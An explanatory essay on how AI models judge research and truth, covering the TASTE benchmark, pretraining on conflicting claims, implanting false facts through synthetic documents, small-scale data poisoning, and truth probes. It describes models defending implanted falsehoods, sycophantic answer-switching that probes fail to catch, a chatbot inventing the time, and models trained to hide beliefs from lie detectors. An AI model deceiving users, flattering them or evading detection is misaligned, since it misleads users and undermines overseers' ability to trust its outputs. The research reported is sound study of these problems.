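Many decisions that call for wisdom have no known right answer, so a test has to compare the model's answers with something else. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared how models and experts judged proposals for AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can look up which proposals are best.

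Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, pairs of researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues found that somebody had misread a proposal in 17% of the disagreements, the researchers expected different experimental results in 23%, and they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently in 21%. After the discussions, researchers who reported strong confidence in a judgment agreed with researchers outside their pair 68% of the time, but agreement stayed near chance when confidence was lower.

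The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. A more common measure, which covers only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%.

Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the worst scored 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by ten points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored at least 60% about half the time. Fable 5's result may be more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer. However, the ranking changed with the question asked. These scores come from asking models to predict which proposal a particular researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues instead asked which proposal was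 better in the model's own opinion, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and overtook Fable 5.

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored only 51% and 48% when predicting the researchers' preferences.

Some of the errors look like failures of metacognition. When both proposals in a pair answered the same research question, models focused on how well each one answered it, although the instructions said not to. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them. The same five models also rated which proposal in each pair was more novel. These ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (between 0.36 and 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own choices, so the models didn't use information that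 would have helped them predict those preferences.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk to each other and change their minds, while the models could not. One of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

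More fundamentally, agreement with experts measures how well a model predicts or shares their preferences, not whether the research they prefer would succeed. One of the ten researchers supplied about 40% of the preferences that count as correct, and all ten came from two organisations, so they may share mistaken assumptions. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. A model that agreed closely with them would still be useful, because it could replace an expert's feedback, but it would also repeat the experts' errors.

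Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far short on specific approaches. This test doesn't rely on ten people's opinions, but it rewards predicting what will be popular, and researchers can be wrong about what is worth doing.

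*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell if a research idea is methodologically sound. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model, accepted every idea that experts considered sound but rejected only 5% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it rejected 56% of the unsound ideas but also about a quarter of the sound ones. The prompt made it stricter but not much better at telling sound ideas from unsound ones. Given Plato's argument, one would expect this from doubt without knowledge of the subject.

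Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest current models, also shows poor judgement. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's own assessment of the model, which mentions "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". In exercises with teams of specialists, the model reviewed literature and analysed data very well, but it cited work of only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations.

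Research results would be a firmer standard than anyone's opinion. Researchers could in principle carry out both proposals in each TASTE pair, which would give the kind of track record that Goldman recommends. But the proposals were modelled on four-month projects, and researchers might still disagree about which results mattered more.

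## Does training on unverified text favour what is true?

A model can judge the limits of its knowledge only if it has some, and it isn't obvious that pretraining provides any. If a corpus contains a true claim and a false one on the same point, the model has to learn to predict both. On the reliabilist view, whether the model has knowledge depends largely on whether it favours the true claim.

Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train small models from scratch on text whose errors they control. Others take a finished model and train it further on something false.

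### Scattered errors and consistent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models had no other training data, so nothing outside these problems could lead them to favour either solution.

In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips. For example, a slip might change the answer to 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* from 2*x* + 15 to 2*x* + 11. In the other, all the errors in problems of a given type came from one false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that *a*(*b* + *c*) becomes *ab* + *c*.

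An obvious test is to see whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one it read. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer beats any single wrong one by ten to one, though the model has no preference for correct answers as a group. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the slips could have produced:

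share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers).

In this example the share is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. A share of 50% therefore means the model reproduces the mixture in its corpus, and a higher share means it favours correct answers.

Training favoured the truth modestly when the errors were random, and not at all when they followed one consistent false rule. The correct answer had a share of 59.0% against random errors in models with 86 million parameters. The biased comparison with a single wrong answer gave 77.6%. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. The share against the false rule was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

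Models also did not favour the truth over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed the names in half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on this collection, the models preferred the true version of new paragraphs to the altered one 46% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Errors can persist through training even when they aren't identical. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. In one corpus, the wrong answer was chosen from these at random. In others, it depended on the last digit of one, two or three numbers in the problem. In the one-number case, for instance, the answer might always be 7 too high if that number ended in 3. The models could learn the one-digit pattern fairly well, and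 the others less well. These are the results for the models with 474 million parameters.

| How the corpus chose its wrong answers | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

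The correct answer lost its advantage once the models could predict the error. But it still had a share of 65.1% against the particular wrong answer that the one-digit pattern picked out, so the result doesn't prove that the models came to favour the false system. The lower overall share could also mean that they were less sure of the correct answer, and Krestnikov couldn't separate the two explanations.

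Users see the answer a model writes, not its probabilities. On new problems, the 86-million-parameter models answered 52.8% correctly after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. Part of this gap arises because random errors are spread across many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely single answer even when the wrong ones together are more likely. That part of the gap doesn't show a preference for truth, but a reliabilist can still count it as a benefit because reliabilists care about how often the answers are true.

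Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper. The main one was that models favour truth in proportion to how much harder a false system is to compress into a short description. The evidence was that replacing one false rule with two raised the model's score on the biased test from 47% to 79%. But the share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the wrong answers. The second claim was that models actively prefer consistent errors, but the apparent preference arose because those wrong answers were shorter. The third was that models of every size lean towards truth. The main experiment found no such leaning in models with 26 million parameters or fewer, though the second corpus showed one from 12 million upwards.

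Models did favour the correct answer over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The correct answer had a share of 55.6% against it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Another variant added cross-checks between different kinds of problem to text with a consistent false rule. Models then preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with 47% to 51% without them. That result comes only from the simpler test, but it suggests that a false rule is easier to reject when the text also contains its consequences.

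All these models are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones were trained on less than half of their text. A model of a different design, with 413 million parameters, showed hardly any leaning towards truth, so the design may matter too. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The experiments show that predicting text doesn't automatically filter out falsehood, even in a subject where the truth follows simple rules.

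### Teaching a model something false

A finished model has been trained on far more than algebra, so a new falsehood has to compete with what it has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 800 times the size of Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models. They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility and usually trained the model on one claim at a time. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, describing a world in which the claim was true. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Researchers call a claim trained into a model this way an implanted fact.

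| Grade | Example of a false claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Absorbed; even a strict internal test could not tell such claims from truths |
| Earlier events, falsely reported | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Absorbed and defended; the strict test missed three of five |
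| Plausible technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly absorbed and defended, but detectable inside the model |
| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some tasks but often abandoned under scrutiny |

A model could repeat a sentence without otherwise treating it as true, so Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to test how deeply each model believed its claim.

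The researchers first tested generality, which is whether the model uses an implanted claim in tasks that don't mention it. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write smart-oven software, write safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Implanted claims carried over well to such tasks. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

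The second test was whether the false beliefs held up when challenged. Researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. The models kept asserting the false claims, apart from some of the least plausible ones, and often urged the opposing model to accept them. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice for cakes, but still answered 450°F.

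Slocum and colleagues tested whether models with implanted facts were just playing along with their training. For comparison, they instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answers to direct questions but struggled to keep up the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The models with implanted facts mostly kept asserting them under the same instruction, so pretence is a poor explanation of their answers.

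The third test compared the model's internal activity for implanted claims with its activity for ordinary truths, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity. A standard probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and trained new probes to find the false ones. The new probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe flags a claim as false, the model may not disbelieve it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected an effect of those words.

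Results were less consistent for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Across all 24 claims, training generally implanted a falsehood more successfully when the original model had given it a higher probability. This roughly fits Hume's advice that an improbable claim should need more testimony. It also leaves a model most vulnerable to falsehoods about subjects where its existing knowledge rules out little, such as recent events and obscure details.

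How widely a model applies an implanted fact may depend on the training method. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of the AI safety lab Apollo Research often found that a model could state an implanted fact when asked but ignored it in later tasks. They got better results by making the training documents resemble the tasks. People also fail to apply things they know, so ignoring a claim in a task doesn't show that the model disbelieved it.

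Training on one falsehood seems to leave most of a model's other beliefs unchanged. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable in a small Llama model. But Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a more general side effect. They gave models the names of 24 real things, such as the mineral olivine, and 24 invented ones, such as "orrenite", and asked which were real.

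The original model, Qwen3-8B, put the average probability of being real at 95% for the real things and about 1% for the invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger then trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. After this training, the averages were 96% and 34%. The copies still classified real things as real and Hogwarts as fictional, but they had become much more likely to accept an unfamiliar name as real.

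This matters more than one wrong fact, because a model must be able to reject unfamiliar made-up claims to notice the limits of its knowledge. Scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem. But all 25 copies had learned a falsehood, so the comparison can't show whether the falsehood caused the problem or whether thousands of confident documents about any unfamiliar subject would have had the same effect.

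### Repetition, style and sources

In most real corpora, a true claim and a false one don't appear equally often. Krestnikov varied the proportions for the consistent false rule, using the smallest model. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, this rose to 90% of pairs. The simpler test is fair here because each problem had only one possible false solution, but it exaggerates the model's preference by counting a slight preference the same as a strong one.

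Popular misconceptions are an everyday example of a false rule that outnumbers the truth. TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, uses questions that tempt people to give a common wrong answer, and Krestnikov cites it as evidence that language models repeated such falsehoods. Models now do much better. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, scored 85.03 on TruthfulQA when it could revise its answers using retrieved documents. Having a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first raised the score only to 85.19.

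The strongest current models may do better still, though the questions have been public for years and some answers have probably entered the training data. The improvement should not be credited to pretraining alone. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces common misconceptions, and gpt-oss-20b had documents to consult. Both involve sources of correction beyond predicting the original corpus.

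Writing style also affects which of two conflicting accounts a model learns. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They trained Llama 2 7B on both and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. It favoured the newspaper version over the novelistic one in 64% of cases overall, and in 80% for birth dates. It also favoured newspapers over social media and correct spelling over bad spelling, each in about 60% of cases. In a test with models of several sizes, larger models favoured newspaper style more strongly.

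These preferences are generally sensible, since careful writers probably get more facts right. Li and colleagues think models acquire them by learning which kinds of text agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies of the same people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of those people, they added further accounts that mostly supported one group. The model then also favoured that group's biographies of the people who had no further accounts. When the added accounts supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference.

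*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises similar results from 2023 and 2024, in which models absorbed more from a source when other training data supported its claims. This resembles Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records, and it happens without anyone labelling the sources. But the track record here is agreement with the rest of the training data, so a newspaper would lose standing if it exposed a popular falsehood and gain standing if it repeated it.

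Slocum and colleagues found that source credibility had almost no effect. When they rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody, the claims took hold equally well. Replacing technical language with plain language made some claims take hold less well. Consistency with the invented world and a clear statement of the claim helped most. The names may have mattered so little because all the new documents agreed with one another, whereas Li and colleagues made the model choose between sources that disagreed.

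Sources matter more clearly when a model reads conflicting documents while answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting details about invented people, places and organisations. The models tended to favour government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, even though repetition alone adds no evidence. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources.

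Models apparently need more than a sensible ranking of sources to use them well. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, found that models' treatment of sources implied a ranking close to human judgement, yet the models had difficulty with the task itself. According to the paper, models often don't see several documents on a subject together during training. Unlike a person comparing two newspapers side by side, a model in pretraining can usually detect a conflict between documents only through what it has already stored.

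### How little planted text it takes

A very large corpus may not protect a model from planted falsehoods. Krestnikov cites 2025 research by Souly and colleagues, who found that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of planted documents, so an attacker would not have to write ten times as much if the corpus were ten times larger. That work concerns attacks in general, and planting a false claim in a model may take more text.

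The implanted-fact studies give a rough idea of how much more. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false beliefs usually began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed more. In 2026, Højmark and Scheurer typically used about 9,600 longer documents. These numbers don't apply directly to an attack on pretraining, because the researchers controlled the last stage of training and the false documents made up a large part of the data in that stage.

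Still, 10,000 documents would be only one in every 100,000 in a corpus of a billion documents. Three hundred random checks would miss all of them more than 99% of the time. Planted documents are also likely to agree with one another, since they serve the same purpose, and Krestnikov's models were worst at filtering out consistent errors.

### What this means for reliabilism

Krestnikov's results with random errors give the reliability view some support. The models favoured correct solutions even though nobody had labelled them as correct. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, only 20% of the text was correct, but the models gave correct answers a share of about 36%. A model can therefore be somewhat more accurate than its training text, as long as the errors are independent enough to spread across different wrong answers. Many ordinary slips of memory and typing are independent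 in this way.

Shared errors weaken the view's claim that the model needs no checks. Training teaches a consistent falsehood about as well as it teaches the truth, so calling the process reliable means little without describing the text. A reliabilist can reply that eyesight also depends on good light. But people can usually tell when a room is dark, while Slocum's models had little sign that anything was wrong and defended false claims with invented details. If those models are typical, a model's confidence after long reflection is weak evidence that its training text was accurate.

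Llama learned the truth about Dustin Johnson's career from its original corpus, but it also accepted the opposite when enough documents reported it. On Goldman's account, this matters only if such documents were a real possibility. They are for a product, a recent election or a little-known politician, where somebody might have the motive and the means to plant them. On those subjects, a model could be right without knowing, as Henry was about the barn in Goldman's example.

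A model is less likely to accept a false claim that conflicts with much else it has learned. Gravity is connected to orbits, tides and much engineering, which may be why belief in the inverse cube law stayed brittle even after 40,000 documents. The private person's birthday has hardly any such connections, so nothing else the model has learned would conflict with a misprint in the obituary.

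## Are language models indifferent to truth?

Pretraining penalises a model for predicting its training text badly, whether or not the text is true. Some philosophers conclude that language models are indifferent to truth, and that even their correct statements are a kind of bluff. Others reply that a system can keep track of the truth because doing so helps it with another task. Researchers can partly test this reply by searching a model's internal activity for a signal that separates true claims from false ones.

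### The bullshit argument

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word "bullshit" a technical meaning. Liars need a view of what is true because they are trying to lead people away from it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading might fill an essay with whatever sounds knowledgeable. Some of it may be correct, but that isn't why the student wrote it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is doing, though it need not misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. The student, for instance, pretends to be reporting what they have learned.

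In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is speech whose speaker is unconcerned with its truth. In "hard" bullshit, the speaker also tries to mislead people about what they are doing. If the program has no intentions, they argue, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, those intentions come from its design, which is meant to produce text resembling a person's, so it still doesn't intend to tell the truth. They accept that true sentences are often likely ones, which could make a chatbot right more often than chance, but they reply that good bullshit usually contains some truth, which helps make it convincing.

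Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They cited the trouble chatbots had with arithmetic in 2023, even when connected to mathematical software, but models now prove previously unproven theorems. Their main argument is about aims, though, so a lower error rate doesn't refute it.

*The Polite Liar* makes a similar argument about post-training. People comparing two answers tend to prefer the complete, confident one and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound sure. In October 2024, a commercial model gave a user the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and replied that it couldn't know the time. The paper calls this "structural indifference", because the score measures how satisfied people are, but not whether the answer is true.

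This is a fair criticism of training on human preferences alone if the raters don't check the answers, but some do. It is less fair to models that developers also train with answer keys, proof checkers and tests that run code, because a wrong answer then gets no reward, however confident it sounds. Such grading can still reward guessing.

Another objection is that Frankfurt's idea doesn't apply to programs. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* presents an article arguing that only something capable of caring about truth can be a bullshitter, and that language models lack this capacity. The soft definition avoids this objection because it requires only a lack of concern. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and its readings are still good evidence of the temperature. On Goldman's view, a thermometer that works well would be a reliable source despite this. The bullshit argument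 therefore gives a reason to deny that a model is sincere, but to find out whether its statements depend on the facts, we have to examine how it produces them.

### Tracking truth without aiming at it

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that critics confuse what training rewards with how the trained system earns the reward. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, not those who believed more truths, yet people track the truth about many things. Registering which claims are true might likewise help a model predict text.

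In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) identify one way a language model could come to distinguish true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so knowing that one statement is false helps to predict the next.

In a simplified example, half of a set of documents name every country's capital correctly, and the other half replace each capital with one of 100 wrong cities at random. A model that can't tell the two kinds of document apart does best by giving the correct city a probability of 50% and each wrong city 0.5%. Its average penalty per capital is about 3.0, using −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the city that appears. If the model can recognise from the first capital which kind of document it is reading, its average penalty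 on later capitals drops to about 2.3. To achieve this reduction, it has to detect whether the first statement was true, though nobody labelled it.

Ravfogel and colleagues built a very small model that learned in this way. It first memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a much longer period, it learned to separate true statements from false ones internally, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. But the mechanism depends on true claims appearing alongside other true claims. A model could class a falsehood as true if the falsehood appears mainly in otherwise accurate documents.

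### When would an internal signal count as a belief?

People can reveal how confident they are by placing bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may have no desire for them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a signal that marks claims as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such a signal a belief, and a model can meet each one to varying degrees.

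| Condition | What the signal must do | Why meeting it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark mostly true claims as true, on subjects the model should know about | Other properties can coincide with truth on the test claims |
| Coherence | Treat rewordings alike, and a claim and its negation as opposites | What most people believe is also fairly coherent |
| Uniformity | Work in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects | The model might not use the signal |
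| Use | Help to determine what the model outputs | A liar also uses true beliefs |

Accuracy doesn't mean being right about everything. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start with remarks about whether it is raining, not with the speaker's views on monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text, because whoever controls that text can deceive the model, much as a demon could deceive a person. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed.

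Researchers can test a signal for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent signal should treat exactly one of "even" and "odd" as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to related questions. This is evidence of coherence in models' outputs, which an internal signal could help explain.

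The charge that language models are indifferent to truth depends mostly on whether they use their internal signals of what is true. A model might contain an accurate signal and ignore it. Researchers can test this by changing the signal and checking whether the model's answers change. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella out in the rain, and researchers then alter its internal activity so that "umbrellas keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on the signal. This doesn't establish that the model is honest, because knowing the truth also helps someone deceive.

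### How to train a probe

Researchers usually look for such a signal with a probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes how to train a linear probe, the simplest kind. The paper's main model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes text in 32 successive stages called layers.

1. Collect statements with known answers, half of them true and half false. One of their sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France."
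2. Give the model one statement at a time and record its activity at a chosen layer when it reaches the final full stop. By then, information from the whole sentence can have reached that point. Each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Average the recordings in the training set and subtract this average from each one.
4. Give each of the 4,096 positions a weight. Multiply each number by its weight, add up the results to get a score *z*, and convert the score to a probability that the statement is true:

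   probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

5. Adjust the weights, over 1,000 small steps, so that the probabilities better match the known answers.
6. Test the finished probe on statements that played no part in its training. Here, Poulis and colleagues set aside 30% of each collection.

Suppose each recording had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1. A recording of (1.5, 1) would score 2, which gives an 88% probability that the statement is true. A recording of (−1, 0.5) would score −2.5, or about 8%. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model. Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction because moving the model's activity in that direction raises the probe's estimate that the statement is true.

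Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no known answers. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and looked for a direction in the model's activity along which the two were opposites. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Azaria and Mitchell used known answers in 2023 to train a small neural network on a model's activity as it read true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that a linear probe was enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that altering the activity it picked out could change whether the model judged a statement true or false.

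Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Their probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann later added negations, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Burns's method was also fragile. The probes had detected something other than truth that matched it in the original statements.

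### Does one signal cover every kind of truth?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth also works on others. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and five types of statement, covering definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, facts within a story (who carried the One Ring to Mordor), and right and wrong conduct. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own type and generally worked well on the other four.

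The same probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model gives the answer the user wants to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions, adding a short biography of an expert user and the answer that user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55, barely better than chance, at separating these answers from ones where the model kept its original choice.

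However, a model that switches its answer isn't necessarily lying. It can be sensible to change your mind about a mathematical question when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with you. If the model changed its mind, a probe that found no lie would be correct. A probe trained on the sycophancy cases could separate the two groups almost perfectly, so something inside the model differed between them, but it might be deference to the user rather than dishonesty.

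In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Here they counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that followed only literal truth would rank the statements backwards and score near 0, and one that followed only the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on the other types again scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

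When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of case, it did about as well on each kind as the best individual probe. The earlier failures therefore don't prove that the model lacks a general signal, since training on a single kind may not find it. But each recording from this model contains 8,192 numbers, so a probe trained on every kind might combine several signals into one. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility, and warn that even a broadly trained probe could miss a new form of deception.

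Post-training also made sycophancy harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the other four types scored 0.74 on the sycophancy cases before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. This gives *The Polite Liar* some support, because it suggests that post-training changes how a model represents pleasing its users. However, a probe trained on sycophancy cases could still detect it.

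### Does the model use the signal?

To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model by adding a direction to its internal activity as it worked. They gave it 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name. On average, directions that worked for only one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% (0.05 on a log scale), while the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07).

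The general direction is thus fairly accurate and uniform, but this test found no sign that the model uses it to produce true answers. The specialised directions show some sign of use but are not uniform. On this evidence, no single signal meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The model seems to represent truth with different signals for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, even without a single representation of what is true.

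The steering result is tentative. The effects were small and seldom changed which answer the model favoured. The questions covered only factual knowledge, but the general direction partly reflected sycophancy. Steering along the sycophancy direction did even more harm. Marks and Tegmark's interventions worked better, but they tested a model that was judging whether statements were true, the task where one would most expect it to use such a signal.

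A model can also have a useful signal of correctness that hardly affects its answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity separately for correct and wrong answers to 50 questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. When they used this direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, the choices were right 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when they chose the answer the model gave the highest probability.

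If that gap reflects knowledge of the facts, the charge of indifference fits these small models fairly well, since they had the information but mostly didn't use it in their answers. But the fault is in how they produce answers, and developers might be able to fix it. The directions also differed between tasks. In two small models, those for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to each other. The direction from science questions still helped with related school subjects but not with TruthfulQA, which is further evidence against uniformity.

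### Recalling and calculating

Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth, while Poulis and colleagues varied how much work a model must do to judge a statement, such as 37 + 15 = 52. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type of statement | Example | How well probes worked (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| A recalled fact | The city of Paris is in France | Almost perfect from an early layer |
| A count of five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 0.82, or 0.57 if trained on counts of two cities |
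| One step of arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Well, but only in later layers |
| Three steps of arithmetic | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Below 0.65 if trained on two-step sums |

The probes thus worked well when a model could recall a fact, and less well when it had to keep track of intermediate results. This doesn't prove that the models couldn't work out the answers, because Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, and recorded the models' activity only at the end of each statement. All four models were also small. A current model that writes out its reasoning could put the intermediate results in that text, where a probe on the original statement wouldn't find them.

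Their experiments also help explain the known problem with negations. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. They classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, apparently because Paris isn't associated with Australia. The signal in these layers depended on the wording as well as the facts. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both forms correctly. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude that the model had a truth direction or that it didn't, depending on the layer.

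Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the results. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts was almost unrelated to the one they had found without it. With the question added, probes trained on one-step sums worked perfectly on simple facts. The model may assess truth more fully when asked, much as a person can read a sentence without considering whether it is true.

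A lie detector has to work on a model that believes one thing and outputs another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and confirmed them from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. When models were simply prompted to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models, but all those that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained models. One that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

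### True, or what people would call true?

Even a probe that passed all these tests might be detecting whether people would call a statement true, rather than whether it is true. Researchers have to train probes on statements whose truth or falsehood is settled, and people usually judge those correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein list several other properties that could be mistaken for truth, including being easy to verify online, being accepted by scientists and being what most Westerners believe. Checking for coherence won't rule these out, since someone who believes that Paris is in France will usually deny that it isn't.

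Some of Ying and colleagues' results fit this reading. The model treats the statement that Frodo carried a ring much like a fact about boiling water, even though Frodo doesn't exist. "What an informed person would agree with" describes what the five types of statement have in common better than literal truth does. Implanted facts complicate this reading, because probes often classified them as true although few people would agree with them. In the models with implanted facts, the signal seems to have followed what the training documents asserted.

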